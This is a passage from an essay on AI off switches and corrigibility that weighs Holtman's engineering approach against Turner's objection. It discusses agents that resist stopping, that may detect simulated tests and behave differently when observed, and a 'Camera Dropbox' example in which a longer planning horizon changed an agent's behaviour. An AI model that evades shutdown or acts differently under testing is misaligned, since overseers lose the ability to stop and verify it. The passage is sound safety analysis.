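He accepted that none of this would work perfectly. In his experience, safety engineers reduce risks without expecting to eliminate them.

This is a good answer for a robot in a workshop. Designers can test the robot with the people, gloves and tools it will meet, then control what enters the workshop. The approach also suits Holtman's off switch better than it suits a system that tries to recognise presses, because the switch's reading has only two values and testers can try both. A camera pointed at the button may capture an image unlike any in the tests, and a fire or an intruder is likely to produce such an image just when people need the switch.

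For a very capable agent, the number of trials needed supports Turner. Suppose the agent misses 1 stop in 10,000 and any miss would be catastrophic. Running 30,000 live trials would then have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Testers could use a simulation or block the agent's actions, but the agent might notice the difference. They could test a weaker agent, but a stronger one might behave differently. In Camera Dropbox, a longer planning horizon was enough to change the agent's behaviour.

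The factory walls don't fully solve this, because the agent works inside them and may produce the new technology that Holtman wants to keep out. One of his safeguards is a supervisor with an off switch, so it can't provide independent protection if the designers are unsure about the off switch. The barriers and automatic devices don't have that problem if they work without the agent's cooperation.
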